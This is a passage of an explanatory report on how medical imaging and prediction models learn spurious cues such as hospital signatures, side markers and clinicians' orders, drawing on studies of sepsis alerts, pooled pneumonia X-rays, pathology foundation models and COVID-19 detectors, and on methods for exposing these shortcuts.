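| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, about 5% of the patients who triggered an alert developed sepsis, the same share as among all patients. An early alert therefore gave clinicians no information about who would develop sepsis.

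*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspects some of the data the model uses unintentionally encode clinicians' suspicion. The results for separate orders fit this explanation. The AUC was 0.61 when the team included only scores from before clinicians ordered fluids, which they did in 29% of the sepsis stays, and 0.53 when it included only scores from before they ordered a blood culture, which they did in 72%.

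Some of the decline probably has other causes. Records contain less information early in a stay, so the task is harder for any model. Taking each patient's highest score may also have lowered the AUC. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about five hours after admission, whereas those without it typically stayed for 86 hours. If the team counted scores until discharge for patients without sepsis, those patients had many more chances to reach a high score, which could help explain why the AUC fell below 0.5.

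Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had reported benefits for patients. Both findings could be right. An alert might speed up treatment by drawing a second clinician's attention to a patient who the first already suspects has sepsis. But that would not show that the model detects sepsis before clinicians do.

The labels can hide the delay. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, researchers asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres when they would start antibiotics in cases based on eight real patients. On average, the clinicians would have started them seven hours before sepsis onset as defined by Sepsis-3, a definition many developers use for their labels. A model that predicts this onset four hours ahead would therefore do so three hours after the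 average clinician would have started treatment.

### Why training favours these cues

Models may learn a spurious cue because it predicts the label better than the visible signs of disease do, as the text marker did in the earlier pneumonia example. A cue may also be easier to extract from an image than those signs are.

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) planted cues in a collection of MRI scans from more than 900 women with breast cancer. The task was to tell image slices that contained a tumour from slices that did not. In the training and validation sets, the researchers took all the slices with tumours from one group and all those without from another. For example, every slice with a tumour came from a scanner with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and every slice without one from a 3-tesla scanner. The test patients came from a random sample in which the cue no longer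 revealed whether a slice contained a tumour.

The table gives the accuracy of two types of neural network for each planted cue, with a comparison in which the researchers planted none.

| Planted cue | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75–76% | 77–81% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% | 52–55% |
| Image upright or upside down | 100% | 52% |
| Ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
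| Menopausal status | 71–85% | 69–71% |
| Type of surgery | 70–75% | 74–77% |

Every planted cue matched the label perfectly during training, but only field strength and orientation reduced test accuracy to about chance. The networks apparently extracted these two much more easily than ethnicity or menopausal status. The training sets for field strength and menopausal status each had 400 patients and about 10,000 images, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference between these two cues. When the team repeated the experiment ten times with different patients, field strength and orientation had the same effect each time.

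People can't tell the two field strengths apart by eye, so a radiologist looking through the training images would not have noticed the problem. But spurious cues in real datasets rarely match the label perfectly, so the experiment may exaggerate the harm they usually do.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, show that a model can learn to use a spurious cue even when it could ignore the cue without losing accuracy. They studied tasks in which the true sign always gives the right answer, a simple rule is enough to use it, and the cue is sometimes wrong. They found that two properties of the training data, a statistical skew and a geometric skew, still lead the model to use the cue.

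The statistical skew is the imbalance between the many training cases in which the cue is right and the few in which it is wrong. It matters because training stops after a limited time. Consider a model that calculates

score = a × sign + b × cue

and diagnoses pneumonia if the score is above zero. In training, the sign and the cue each have the value +1 if they point to pneumonia and −1 if they point to its absence. The sign is always right, and the cue is right in 95% of cases. Both weights, a and b, start at zero. At first, increasing a improves the score in every case, while increasing b improves it in 95% of cases and worsens it in 5%. The weight b therefore starts growing 90% as fast as a.

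Suppose training uses an exponential loss, a penalty that keeps shrinking as the score moves further in the right direction. The weight b levels off at ½ ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 1.47, where the cases in which the cue helps balance those in which it hurts. The weight a keeps growing, but ever more slowly. When a reaches 2.0, b is about 1.2. Reaching a = 4.0 takes nearly ten times as much training as reaching 2.0, and b is then about 1.4.

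Because a is always larger than b, the model classifies every training case correctly, and it would score 100% on an internal test with equally clear signs. Suppose a patient with early pneumonia has a fainter sign, with a value of 0.5, and no marker. After the shorter training, the score is 2.0 × 0.5 − 1.2, or −0.2, so the model classifies the patient as free of pneumonia. After the longer training, the score is about 0.6, and the model detects the pneumonia. If the cue had matched the diagnosis in only half the training cases, b would have stayed at zero.

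The geometric skew concerns the margin, the distance between a model's decision boundary and the nearest training cases. Training tends to favour a rule with a wide margin. The more cases a model must separate by their true signs alone, the harder it is to keep the margin wide. A model can often widen the margin by using the spurious cue for the many cases where the cue is right, and using the true signs just enough to correct the few exceptions. This effect can persist however long training lasts.

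Nagarajan and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a model to sort images of handwritten digits into two groups, 0–4 and 5–9. They added a feature that acted like a background colour and usually matched the correct group in training, then reversed the match in the test. The more closely the colour matched the group in training, the less accurate the model was in the test, even though the digits alone were enough to solve the task.

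They also proved that, in easy tasks without either skew, the models they analysed don't rely on the cue. The proofs cover linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as in the example above. For neural networks, the evidence comes from experiments on altered collections of everyday images. Medical images are usually harder to classify. Their signs of disease can be faint or ambiguous, so a cue may be more predictive and easier to extract than those signs, and may also benefit from both skews.

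### When a cue is useful information

Doctors routinely use information that isn't visible in the diseased tissue. A recent fall makes a hip fracture more likely, and Badgeley and colleagues note that clinicians interpret images better when they know the patient's circumstances. Even the choice of scanner can be informative if it reflects a nurse's judgement of how badly the patient is hurt.

Whether a model should use such information depends partly on who uses its output. Badgeley and colleagues argue that a model working on its own can benefit from patient and workflow variables, even if nobody knows that it uses them. The problem arises when a radiologist combines the model's output with the same facts and so counts them twice.

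Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture, and arriving at the emergency department after a fall multiplies the odds of a fracture by four, raising the risk to 11%. If a model flags such a patient's X-ray only because it detects the emergency department's scanner, the flag adds nothing to what the radiologist already knows. A radiologist who mistakes the flag for independent evidence from the bone would multiply the odds by four again and estimate the risk at 33%.

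Badgeley and colleagues simulated this mistake by combining the image model's predictions with the patient variables as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. When they added the workflow variables, the figures were 0.90 and 0.91. These losses are small, but the AUC wouldn't show whether the estimated risks had become much too high.

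Whether a model is good also depends on how its predictions will be used. According to Caruana, the model that rates patients with asthma as low risk is a good one for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under the usual care. But it needs repair before a hospital uses it to choose treatment, because the hospital's decision can change that care.

A workflow cue loses its value if the hospital replaces its emergency scanner or starts sending all patients to one machine. Developers who want to use such information can enter it as a separate variable, so clinicians can see how much it contributes and adjust for it. Clinicians can't do that when a network extracts it from the image without anyone knowing.

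Cues that result from clinicians' suspicion or treatment are most dangerous in a model meant to find what clinicians have missed. A patient whose illness nobody has noticed has no pen mark around the mole, no blood culture on order and no drain in the chest. A model that relies on those cues is more likely to miss the disease in that patient than in a patient whose doctors already know about it.

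## How pooling hospitals inflates the score

Developers often pool images from several hospitals because training a model takes many cases and variety may help the model work elsewhere. But if a disease is much more common at one hospital than another, pooling makes the hospital itself a cue for the disease, as in the invented example of the lung hospital and the general clinic.

### A pneumonia model trained at two hospital systems

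In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this effect with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
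| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients who were too ill to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels differed too. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays counted a case as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The gap in the table therefore reflects both how ill the patients were and how each hospital's X-rays were labelled.

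The team trained the same type of neural network on Mount Sinai's X-rays, on NIH's, and on both together. The table gives each model's AUC on X-rays from patients who were not in its training data.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

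Training on X-rays from both hospitals hardly changed how well the model ranked patients within either one. Yet its AUC on the pooled X-rays was 0.931, far above its AUC at Mount Sinai or NIH alone. The team also tested a rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, which had an AUC of 0.861.

A hospital that relied on the pooled result would get many more false alarms than it expected. To imitate screening, the team set a threshold for each test set at which the jointly trained model flagged 95% of the pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, the model cleared 71% of the cases without pneumonia in the pooled set, but only 45% at Mount Sinai and 23% at NIH.

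### Splitting the AUC by hospital

A pooled AUC can exceed the AUC at every hospital in the pool because many of its ill-healthy pairs combine an ill patient from one hospital with a healthy patient from another. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, write the pooled AUC as a weighted sum:

AUC = Σ w(i, j) × AUC(i, j)

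Here w(i, j) is the share of pairs in which the ill patient comes from hospital i and the healthy patient from hospital j, and AUC(i, j) is the share of those pairs that the model ranks correctly. The sum covers every combination of hospitals. Sudjianto and Liu work on credit and fraud models, but *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) had already applied the same decomposition to clinical models with two groups of patients.

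Mount Sinai and NIH together have 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia and 138,648 without. Matching each X-ray with pneumonia to each one without gives about 2.2 billion pairs, which the next table splits by hospital. The fourth column shows how the trivial rule ranks each kind of pair. The last column shows the same for a model that always ranks Mount Sinai X-rays above NIH X-rays but ranks patients within each hospital as well as the jointly trained model did.

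| X-ray with pneumonia | X-ray without pneumonia | Share of pairs | Correct, by hospital alone | Correct, by hospital plus ranking within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | 50% | 80.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | 50% | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| All pairs | | 100% | 85.7% | 92.9% |

Nearly three quarters of the pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A model can rank all of these correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking by hospital gives the wrong order only in the 1.7% of pairs where the patient with pneumonia is from NIH and the other is from Mount Sinai.

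The totals, 0.857 and 0.929, are close to the 0.861 and 0.931 that Zech and colleagues reported. They are this report's reconstruction from the full datasets, while the team tested its models on only about a fifth of the patients. The study's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that about 36% of the Mount Sinai test X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones had a pneumonia label. With those shares, the same calculation gives 0.860 and 0.931.

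This agreement doesn't prove that the model sorted patients by hospital, since some of the Mount Sinai patients may have looked sicker. The reported AUCs imply that the model trained only at Mount Sinai ranked about 89% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly, and the one trained only at NIH about 79%. Neither could have learned from its training data that pneumonia was rarer at NIH. They may have responded to real signs of illness, or to features such as portable equipment that happened to differ between the hospitals.

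Training on both hospitals raised the figure to about 98%, but the ranking within each hospital stayed almost the same. If the model had become better at reading lungs, that ranking would probably have improved too. Learning which hospital had more pneumonia would improve only the ranking of patients from different hospitals against each other.

The decomposition also explains most of the jointly trained model's apparent loss of skill at Indiana. Its AUC fell from 0.931 on the pooled data to 0.815 at Indiana, mostly because a test at one hospital contains no cross-hospital pairs. Its AUC within each training hospital was slightly lower than 0.815. The Indiana estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because there were only 39 pneumonia cases.

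### Changing the prevalence on purpose

To test whether differences in prevalence caused the inflation, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital. Overall, 5% of the patients in each group had pneumonia, but the team varied how it divided the cases between the hospitals. The table also shows the AUC that ranking patients by hospital alone would give, calculated from the pairs as before.

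| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC by hospital alone | Model's AUC, pooled test | Model's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals differed in prevalence, the higher the model scored on the pooled test. When the hospitals had equal prevalence, its AUC was about the same on the pooled data and at Indiana. Every model trained on hospitals with unequal prevalence did significantly worse at Indiana than on the pooled test.

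This is strong evidence that unequal prevalence inflates the pooled score, but the evidence that it also makes a model worse at a new hospital is weaker. The Indiana AUCs in the table are all lower than the balanced model's 0.732, but their confidence intervals extend about 0.09 in each direction and overlap. The original jointly trained model was also trained on hospitals with very unequal prevalence, and it did better at Indiana than either single-hospital model, perhaps because it learned from more patients.

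### Recognising the hospital from the image

A model can use the hospital as a cue only if it can tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 test X-rays from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right.

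Covering the token would not have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into a grid of 49 regions. On average, the network could identify NIH with at least 95% certainty from any one of 36 regions alone. They suggest that subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images may be responsible.

Even a single hospital's images can be pooled from different sources. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

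Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%. That difference is too small to inflate the AUC much, since ranking these patients by department alone would give an AUC of about 0.51. The effect could be larger for departments that differ more, such as intensive care and an outpatient clinic.

### Site signatures in pathology

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin sections of tissue, which laboratories preserve, stain and often scan into digital images. Each laboratory does this a little differently, which leaves a signature in its images. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) examined these signatures in slides from over 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection with slides from many hospitals.

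A neural network could identify which hospital had submitted a slide, with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998 depending on the cancer. A model given only clinical facts about the patients averaged 0.623, which suggests that the network relied mainly on how laboratories had prepared and scanned the tissue. Stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of all slides towards a common standard, made the hospital harder to identify, but the average AUC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and normalisation method.

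Howard and colleagues then measured how much these signatures helped models predict 58 facts about patients and tumours. They divided the slides into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. In the ordinary version, slides from one hospital could appear in both training and test data, but in what they call preserved-site cross-validation, all slides from a hospital stayed in the same part.

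Keeping the hospitals apart lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. The models could no longer predict 20 of the 56 features that they could predict in the ordinary test. For patients with breast cancer, the AUC for predicting genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, about the same as chance. Hospitals serve different populations, so a model that identifies the hospital can often predict a patient's ancestry.

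The hospital signatures mattered most for features that are hard to see in the tissue and unevenly spread across hospitals. Scores for features with a clear basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade, mostly changed little, so the results don't mean that pathology models in general only recognise hospitals.

Many newer pathology systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a vast collection of tissue images, usually without diagnostic labels. It turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and developers train a smaller model on those features to make a particular diagnosis. Even with this broad training, the features still reflect differences between hospitals.

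De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten foundation models on tissue from five cancers and five centres. A simple classifier using the features of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. They also classified each image by the most similar images in the collection. When Phikon-v2's features led to the wrong cancer type, the closest image of that type came from the same centre as the misclassified image in more than 95% of cases, compared with about 20% expected if the centre had no effect.

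A larger study reached a similar result. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 foundation models on PathoROB, a benchmark covering 34 medical centres, and found weaknesses in all of them. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, reports that the models' features identified the source hospital with 88–98% accuracy. In one example, a model confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

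A model may not use every cue it can detect, so directly comparing pooled and within-hospital AUCs is more informative. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on TCGA with five foundation models.

| Predicted feature | Pooled AUC | AUC within submitting sites |
|---|---|---|
| High number of mutations in the tumour | 0.84–0.88 | 0.60–0.69 |
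| Mutation in the gene TP53 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.73–0.79 |
| Older age | 0.65–0.70 | 0.55–0.60 |

The drop in the score for predicting the number of mutations is large, but the laboratory's signature may explain only part of it. Each site code in TCGA covers a single type of cancer, and some cancers typically have many more mutations than others. A model can therefore rank patients well across sites by recognising the type of cancer. The differences between cancers are real biology, but recognising them is of little use to a doctor who already knows which cancer the patient has.

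### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to calculate the AUC within each hospital and average the results. If each hospital is weighted by its number of pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, the average for Zech's jointly trained model is about 0.79, compared with a pooled AUC of 0.931. This method requires enough ill and healthy patients at every hospital. Steiner and colleagues left out sites with fewer than five of either, and even the 39 pneumonia cases at Indiana gave only a rough estimate.

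A within-hospital average also measures something different from a pooled AUC. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) point out that such an average suits rankings used only within each group. If one team of radiologists reads X-rays from several hospitals in the order of the model's scores, comparisons across hospitals matter as well.

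Those comparisons can also lower the pooled AUC. Movahhedrad and colleagues describe a scoring method that ranks perfectly within each group but gives each group a separate range of scores, so everyone in one group outranks everyone in another. With three equal-sized groups, each half ill, its pooled AUC is only 0.67. A pooled AUC depends on the mix of hospitals in the test, and changing that mix can change which of two models looks better.

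Another remedy is to give every hospital the same prevalence, as in the balanced group of the pneumonia experiment, so that the hospital no longer predicts the label. But this can mean discarding a lot of data. If a team lowered Mount Sinai's prevalence to NIH's by removing pneumonia cases, it would keep only about 340 of Mount Sinai's 14,515. Raising NIH's prevalence to Mount Sinai's by removing healthy cases would leave only about 2,600 of NIH's 110,767. Balancing also doesn't remove differences between departments, or differences in how ill the patients are and how strict the labels are.

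Developers can also keep hospitals apart when they divide the data, as Howard and colleagues did. A model then can't score higher by learning the prevalence at a hospital that appears in the test. This split only works with enough hospitals to form balanced parts. For one feature of colorectal tumours, a single part contained over three quarters of the patients because one organisation had supplied most of the data. A lower score after such a split may also have other causes, such as real differences between patients or, for rare mutations, chance.

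Splitting the data by hospital doesn't remove cross-hospital pairs from a pooled AUC. Zech's Mount Sinai model was trained without NIH images, yet its pooled AUC of 0.862 was higher than its AUC at either hospital. Developers who split by hospital should therefore still report the AUC for each hospital separately.

Some researchers try to remove the signature from the model itself. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) gave ten foundation models additional training to do this. The models' average score on PathoROB's robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The index is higher when a model's features reflect biology more than the medical centre. The work comes from Waiv, a company that develops such models.

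Before this training, Phikon-v2's features for lymph node tissue from five Dutch centres formed clusters that partly matched the centres and had no relation to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, the clusters largely matched the presence of cancer and hardly reflected the centres, although none of the five had supplied images for the additional training. Overall performance on other pathology tasks also improved, so removing the signature need not reduce accuracy. But even with a higher average index, a diagnostic model built on the features may still be influenced by the hospital. Kömen and colleagues found that the corrections they tested reduced hospital-related errors but didn't eliminate them.

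All these remedies address differences between hospitals, so they can miss a cue that accompanies the disease everywhere, such as a chest drain in patients with a collapsed lung. A model that relies on such a cue may do well even in an external test.

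## What testing at a new hospital shows and misses

The usual safeguard against shortcuts is an external test. A model that relies on one hospital's marker should score worse at a hospital that doesn't print one, even if the testers don't suspect there is a marker.

An external test can change which of two models appears better. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) compared two models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They trained one on COVIDx, a public collection of about 30,000 images released by computer scientists, and the other on about 25,000 images from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group. The Henry Ford patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals over the same eight months, and all had a laboratory test for the virus within a week of the X-ray. The table gives each model's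 AUC.

| Trained on | Internal test | University of Wisconsin | Valencia region, Spain | MIDRC (many institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Anyone choosing by the internal test would have picked the COVIDx model, which did little better than guessing everywhere else.

Zhang and colleagues found that a likely reason was the images' contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its software. They took 46,894 X-rays without abnormal findings, split them at random, altered the contrast or sharpness of one half and trained networks to tell the halves apart. These networks had not been trained to recognize disease, so they should not be able to separate COVID-19 patients from others in a well-assembled dataset. On COVIDx, the networks trained on sharpness separated them with an AUC of 0.84, and those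 trained on contrast with an AUC of 0.81. On the three outside datasets, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

The Henry Ford model's steady AUC is reassuring, but a model can also keep a steady AUC by relying on a cue present at every hospital in the comparison.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated both possibilities in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. Several teams had reported very accurate COVID-19 detectors trained on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. DeGrave and colleagues trained neural networks in the same way.

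The positive cases came from GitHub-COVID, a set of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, 312 of them labeled as COVID-19. Nearly all the negative cases came from the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays, which the 2018 pneumonia study also used. The source of an X-ray was therefore an almost perfect guide to its diagnosis, whereas the hospital was only a partial guide in the 2018 study. A rule that ranked every GitHub-COVID image above every NIH image, without using any sign of illness, would have an AUC above 0.999.

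Some training methods discourage a model from using the source of an image, but they don't help when source and diagnosis match this closely, because a model that can't distinguish the sources can't distinguish the diagnoses either.

The team built a second dataset that looked safer because all its images came from the Valencia region and one research group had published them. It combined 96,270 COVID-19-negative X-rays from a single hospital with 1,596 COVID-19-positive X-rays taken at several hospitals over a different period. The team trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

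| Trained on | Internal AUC | AUC on the other dataset | Share of above-chance AUC lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH and GitHub-COVID | 0.992 | 0.76 | 47% |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 | 60% |

DeGrave and colleagues describe the first result as a loss of half the predictive performance. The networks scored 0.492 above the chance level of 0.5 on the internal test and 0.26 above it on the external one. The university's announcement (Allen School, 2021) loosely describes this as accuracy falling by half.

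The team expected the Valencia dataset to contain fewer spurious cues, but networks trained on it lost even more performance. Collecting images within one region therefore does not prevent spurious cues if the ill and healthy patients still come from different hospitals or time periods.

### Other explanations for the drop

A score can fall at a new hospital for reasons other than shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues tested some of them.

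Large models can be more prone to learning spurious cues, so the team trained two simpler kinds of model, but these had external AUCs of only 0.49 to 0.70. The original networks had learned to recognise 14 other conditions alongside COVID-19, which might have interfered, so the team also trained networks on COVID-19 alone. Their external AUCs were 0.74 and 0.62, no better than before.

The two datasets might also have defined COVID-19 differently. Authors tend to publish X-rays that show the disease clearly. The Valencia labels, however, came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with normal-looking lungs. The team relabelled the Valencia images, counting a case as positive only if a radiologist had also noted possible signs of COVID-19. The external AUC of networks trained on those images rose from 0.70 to 0.74, a change well within the variation between training runs.

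These checks make a shortcut the most likely explanation, but they don't rule out, for example, that a network learned real signs of COVID-19 in clean hospital images and failed to recognise them in copies taken from journal pages. The team had to examine the networks more directly to find out what they responded to.

### What the networks responded to

The team first made saliency maps, which mark the image regions that most influenced a model's output. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares an image with many reference images, in this case training images without COVID-19. For each pixel i it calculates the average of

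(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

where x is the image, x′ is a reference image and f is the model's output. The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how much the output responds to a small change in that pixel, at a random blend of the two images. A pixel gets a high value if it differs from the reference and the output is sensitive to the difference.

The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where signs of COVID-19 appear. They also often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and in some images the corners or the diaphragm. Researchers disagree about how much to trust these maps, so the team used two other methods as well.

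One method produced counterfactual images, which are X-rays edited to show what would change the model's answer. The team trained a pair of networks, one to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it and the other to do the reverse. Two more networks were trained to distinguish the edited images from real ones, which pushed the first pair to make convincing changes. Training also penalized the first pair when converting an image and then converting it back did not restore the original, which discouraged needless changes.

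The altered images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect. But side markers also appeared or disappeared, and the brightness of the borders changed. The COVID-19 detectors reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class. Their answers reversed because the changes affected enough of the features they used, but this result does not show which changes mattered.

The other method changed one feature at a time. The team swapped the side markers between a COVID-19-positive X-ray and a negative one. In a separate test, they moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive X-rays. The detector outputs log-odds, which the table also converts to probabilities.

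| Change to one X-ray | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability of COVID-19 before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Shoulders of a negative image move to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

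Pasting anything into an image might change a neural network's score, so as a control the team made 1,000 similar changes for each original one, using randomly chosen patches of the same size. None of the random swaps lowered the positive image's score by more than swapping the marker did, and only four in 1,000 raised the negative image's score by more. The result for the shoulders was the same.

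This is stronger evidence than the maps, because the team changed the marker and measured the effect. One small marker raised the estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one in two. The positive image still scored 98.8% without its marker, so the detector was also using something else. These figures are for individual X-rays, so they do not show how often a marker would change a diagnosis.

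### Cues that also work at the new hospital

DeGrave and colleagues argue that even the external AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70 may come partly from shortcuts, because some cues also work at the new site. The scores may therefore overstate what the networks had learned about COVID-19 itself.

In the study, networks trained to predict a patient's sex and the projection (whether the X-rays passed through the body from front to back or from back to front) had AUCs of about 0.95 or higher, even on the dataset they had not trained on. A COVID-19 detector could therefore recognise both features at a new hospital. Whether they would help it there depends on whether they are linked to the disease in the same way as in its training data. Readers can check this using the study's description of its patients.

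| | NIH (no COVID-19) | GitHub-COVID (mostly COVID-19) | Valencia, without COVID-19 | Valencia, with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |
| Front-to-back images | 40.0% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
| Average age | 46.9 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 |

In both datasets, men were more common in the COVID-19 source, and ranking all men above all women would give an AUC of about 0.54 in each. The links with projection and age reversed between the datasets. For example, ranking front-to-back images above the others would give an AUC of about 0.77 in Valencia but only 0.43 in the other dataset. An external test would therefore lower the score of a network that relied on projection or age, but would not reveal that a network relied on sex.

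The shoulders also tended to sit higher in the COVID-19 images of both datasets, so a network that was trained on one and relied on shoulder position would have kept some of its score on the other.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. For the networks trained in Valencia, this follows if shortcuts caused the whole 60% loss. The networks trained on NIH and GitHub-COVID kept 53% of their above-chance AUC, so for them the conclusion also requires that cues such as sex and positioning account for at least a small part of what remained. This is plausible, but the team didn't measure how much those cues contributed.

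A cue that works everywhere can still mislead doctors. DeGrave gives the example of a system that infers COVID-19 from its estimate that a patient is elderly, because the disease is more common in older people. The Allen School quotes him as saying that the shortcut "is not wrong per se", but that doctors would expect the finding to come from signs of disease in the image. He also thought hospitals rarely or never used such models to treat patients, since they had laboratory tests.

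An external test is therefore most informative when the new hospital differs from the training hospitals in the cues a model might use.

### Accuracy on the line

Despite these failures, there is a good argument for trusting internal scores when choosing between models. Accuracy may fall at a new hospital, but if it falls predictably for every model, the model with the highest internal score will still be the most accurate there.

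*Accuracy on the Line* gave this pattern its name, because the models lie close to a rising line when their accuracy on familiar data is graphed against their accuracy on unfamiliar data. The pattern held for photographs of everyday objects, satellite images and wildlife camera pictures, and across different types of model, amounts of training data and lengths of training. The correlation was weaker for the tissue images in Camelyon17.

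Many researchers have taken such results to mean that spurious cues seldom do much harm in practice. If these cues often did, the models that used them most would score highest at the hospital where they were trained and lowest at other hospitals, and the line relating the two scores would slope downwards.

Teney and colleagues cite an explanation of the rising line that depends on two conditions. The same kinds of cases must be about equally common in both places, and a more accurate model must rarely fail on cases that a less accurate one gets right. A shortcut breaks the second condition, because a model that relies on markers misses pneumonia in patients without one, while a less accurate model that examines the lungs may find it. The line can still rise if there are few such patients, as an invented example with three models and 1,000 patients at a new hospital shows.

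| Model | Accuracy at home | On 700 patients | On the other 300 | On all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 70% | 73.5% |
| B | 85% | 82% | 65% | 76.9% |
| C | 90% | 89% | 60% | 80.3% |

Models that are more accurate at the original hospital are also more accurate overall at the new one. But model C is the worst choice for the 300 patients in the fourth column.

### Searching for patients for whom the ranking reverses

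Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such patients in real datasets. Their method, OODSelect, does not need to know anything about the patients in advance, such as their age or whether they have a chest drain. It has four steps:

1. Train many models on the home data and measure the accuracy of each on held-out home cases.
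2. Run every model on every outside image, and record a 1 if the answer is right and a 0 if it is wrong.
3. Choose a subset size S, and search for the S images that make the correlation between home accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible.
4. Measure the correlation again with models that took no part in the search.

Trying every possible subset would take far too long, so in the third step the method gives each image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

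corr(a, Zs / S) + λ × (S − Σ sⱼ)²

Here a is the list of the models' home accuracies, Z is the table of right and wrong answers, and Zs / S gives each model's accuracy on the weighted images. Before calculating the correlation, the method rescales both sets of accuracies to spread out values near 0% and 100%. The second term, a penalty with strength λ, keeps the total weight close to S. Without it, the search could select only a handful of images.

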